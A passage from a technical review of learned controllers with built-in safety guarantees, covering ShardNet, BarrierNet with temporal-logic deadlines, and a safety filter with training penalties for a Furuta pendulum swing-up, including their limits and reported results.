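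ShardNet requires an exact piecewise linear model and a set in which the system can always stay. This set is hard to find, so the tests used only two state variables. The projection must also run at every time step and is the slowest part of the controller. If no safe input exists, the layer has no output and a backup controller must take over.

Chung and Kousik also tried learning the safe set with a neural network. With an unverified set, 20 of 3,000 trajectories broke the safety constraints and 5 reached a state for which the layer had no output. There were no failures with two verified sets, although each rollout lasted only ten steps.

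The two verified sets differ in size because the methods handled false alarms differently. An earlier method penalised every counterexample that its approximate verifier returned, including states that were actually safe. Chung and Kousik checked each counterexample exactly and penalised only the real violations, which gave a safe set three times as large. Penalising false counterexamples can thus make a controller cautious by shrinking the region where it is allowed to operate.

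### Barrier constraints in the last layer

BarrierNet is a final layer that outputs the control input closest to the one the rest of the network computes, subject to barrier conditions. *Learning Robust and Correct Controllers from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications Using BarrierNet* (Liu, Xiao and Belta, 2023) extended it to tasks with deadlines. For example, if a position x has to reach 0.5 by a certain time, the barrier condition is x − 0.5 + γ(t) ≥ 0. γ starts high enough for the condition to hold and falls to zero by the deadline, so x must be at least 0.5 by then.

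The layer has trainable parameters that set how fast the system can approach each boundary. Training them replaces much of the manual design in earlier barrier methods. Liu and colleagues report higher robustness than a controller with fixed barriers. The method needs a known model in which the control input enters linearly. It handles the time operators "always" and "eventually", but not "until" or nested operators.

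At run time, the layer solves a quadratic program, a small optimisation problem, at every step. This program can have no solution even when a safe input exists. Take a car at distance d from a wall with speed v and acceleration u. The input changes the speed directly but the distance only indirectly, so the barrier condition has to be differentiated twice. With parameters p₁ and p₂, it becomes

u ≤ p₂(p₁d − v) − p₁v.

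If both parameters are 1, the program requires a car 10 m from the wall at 8 m/s to brake at 6 m/s² or more. The car can brake at only 4 m/s², so the program has no solution, even though full braking would stop the car within 8 m. Liu and colleagues assume that the task can be achieved from every starting state, but this does not guarantee that the program has a solution at every step. *Feasibility-aware Learning of Robust Temporal Logic Controllers using BarrierNet* addresses this problem.

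The guarantee also has a small gap between updates. The underlying theorem requires the barrier condition to hold at all times, but the layer checks it only at each update and then holds the input constant until the next.

### What a penalty adds to a safety filter

*An Integrated Architecture for Data-Efficient Real-Time Neural Imitation* (De Baecke, Acerbo and colleagues, 2026) uses a penalty even though a final layer already guarantees the constraint. The network imitates a slow planner that swings up a Furuta pendulum, a pendulum attached to the end of a rotating arm. The final layer is a safety filter that replaces any unsafe output with the nearest input that keeps the system in a set where it can stay safe. The penalty in the training loss is a logarithmic barrier inside the filter's limits and a squared hinge outside them.

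The penalty is useful mainly because the filter blocks the imitation loss's gradient when the network's output is outside the permitted range. The pendulum has a single control input, so the filter clips the output to that range. Suppose the upper limit is 5, the planner's input is 3 and the network outputs 8. The filter changes the 8 to 5, and the imitation loss compares 5 with 3. Lowering the output to 7.9 still gives 5 after clipping, so the imitation loss has no gradient. The squared hinge penalty does have a gradient at 8, and it moves the output back towards the permitted range, where the network can learn from the imitation loss again.

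The logarithmic barrier can't do this because it is switched off outside the limits. De Baecke and colleagues found that training with the barrier alone was unstable, so they added the squared hinge. They did not test the filter without either penalty, or with only the squared hinge, so it is unclear whether the barrier helps.

The barrier may slow the controller down, because the fastest way to swing up a pendulum often uses the largest permitted input and the barrier pushes the output away from that limit. In simulation, the network took a median of 1.62 seconds to reach the target, compared with 1.35 seconds for the planner. De Baecke and colleagues suggest that insufficient training or conflicting examples caused the difference, but the barrier is another possible cause.

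In 1,000 trials from random starts, the network succeeded 95.7% of the time and the planner 95.8%. The network's longest computation took about 1 ms on a graphics processor, while the planner's took 733 ms. The success rates measure how often the pendulum reached the target, not how often the filter had to intervene, so they do not show whether the penalties taught the network to stay within the limits by itself.

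A network that rarely needs the filter would have an advantage, because the filter picks the nearest safe input, which isn't always a good one for the task. But it would not provide independent protection against errors in the model, because the penalties use the filter's limits, which come from the same model. The controller also completed the swing-up on a real pendulum, along trajectories close to the simulated ones, but the paper shows only five runs.
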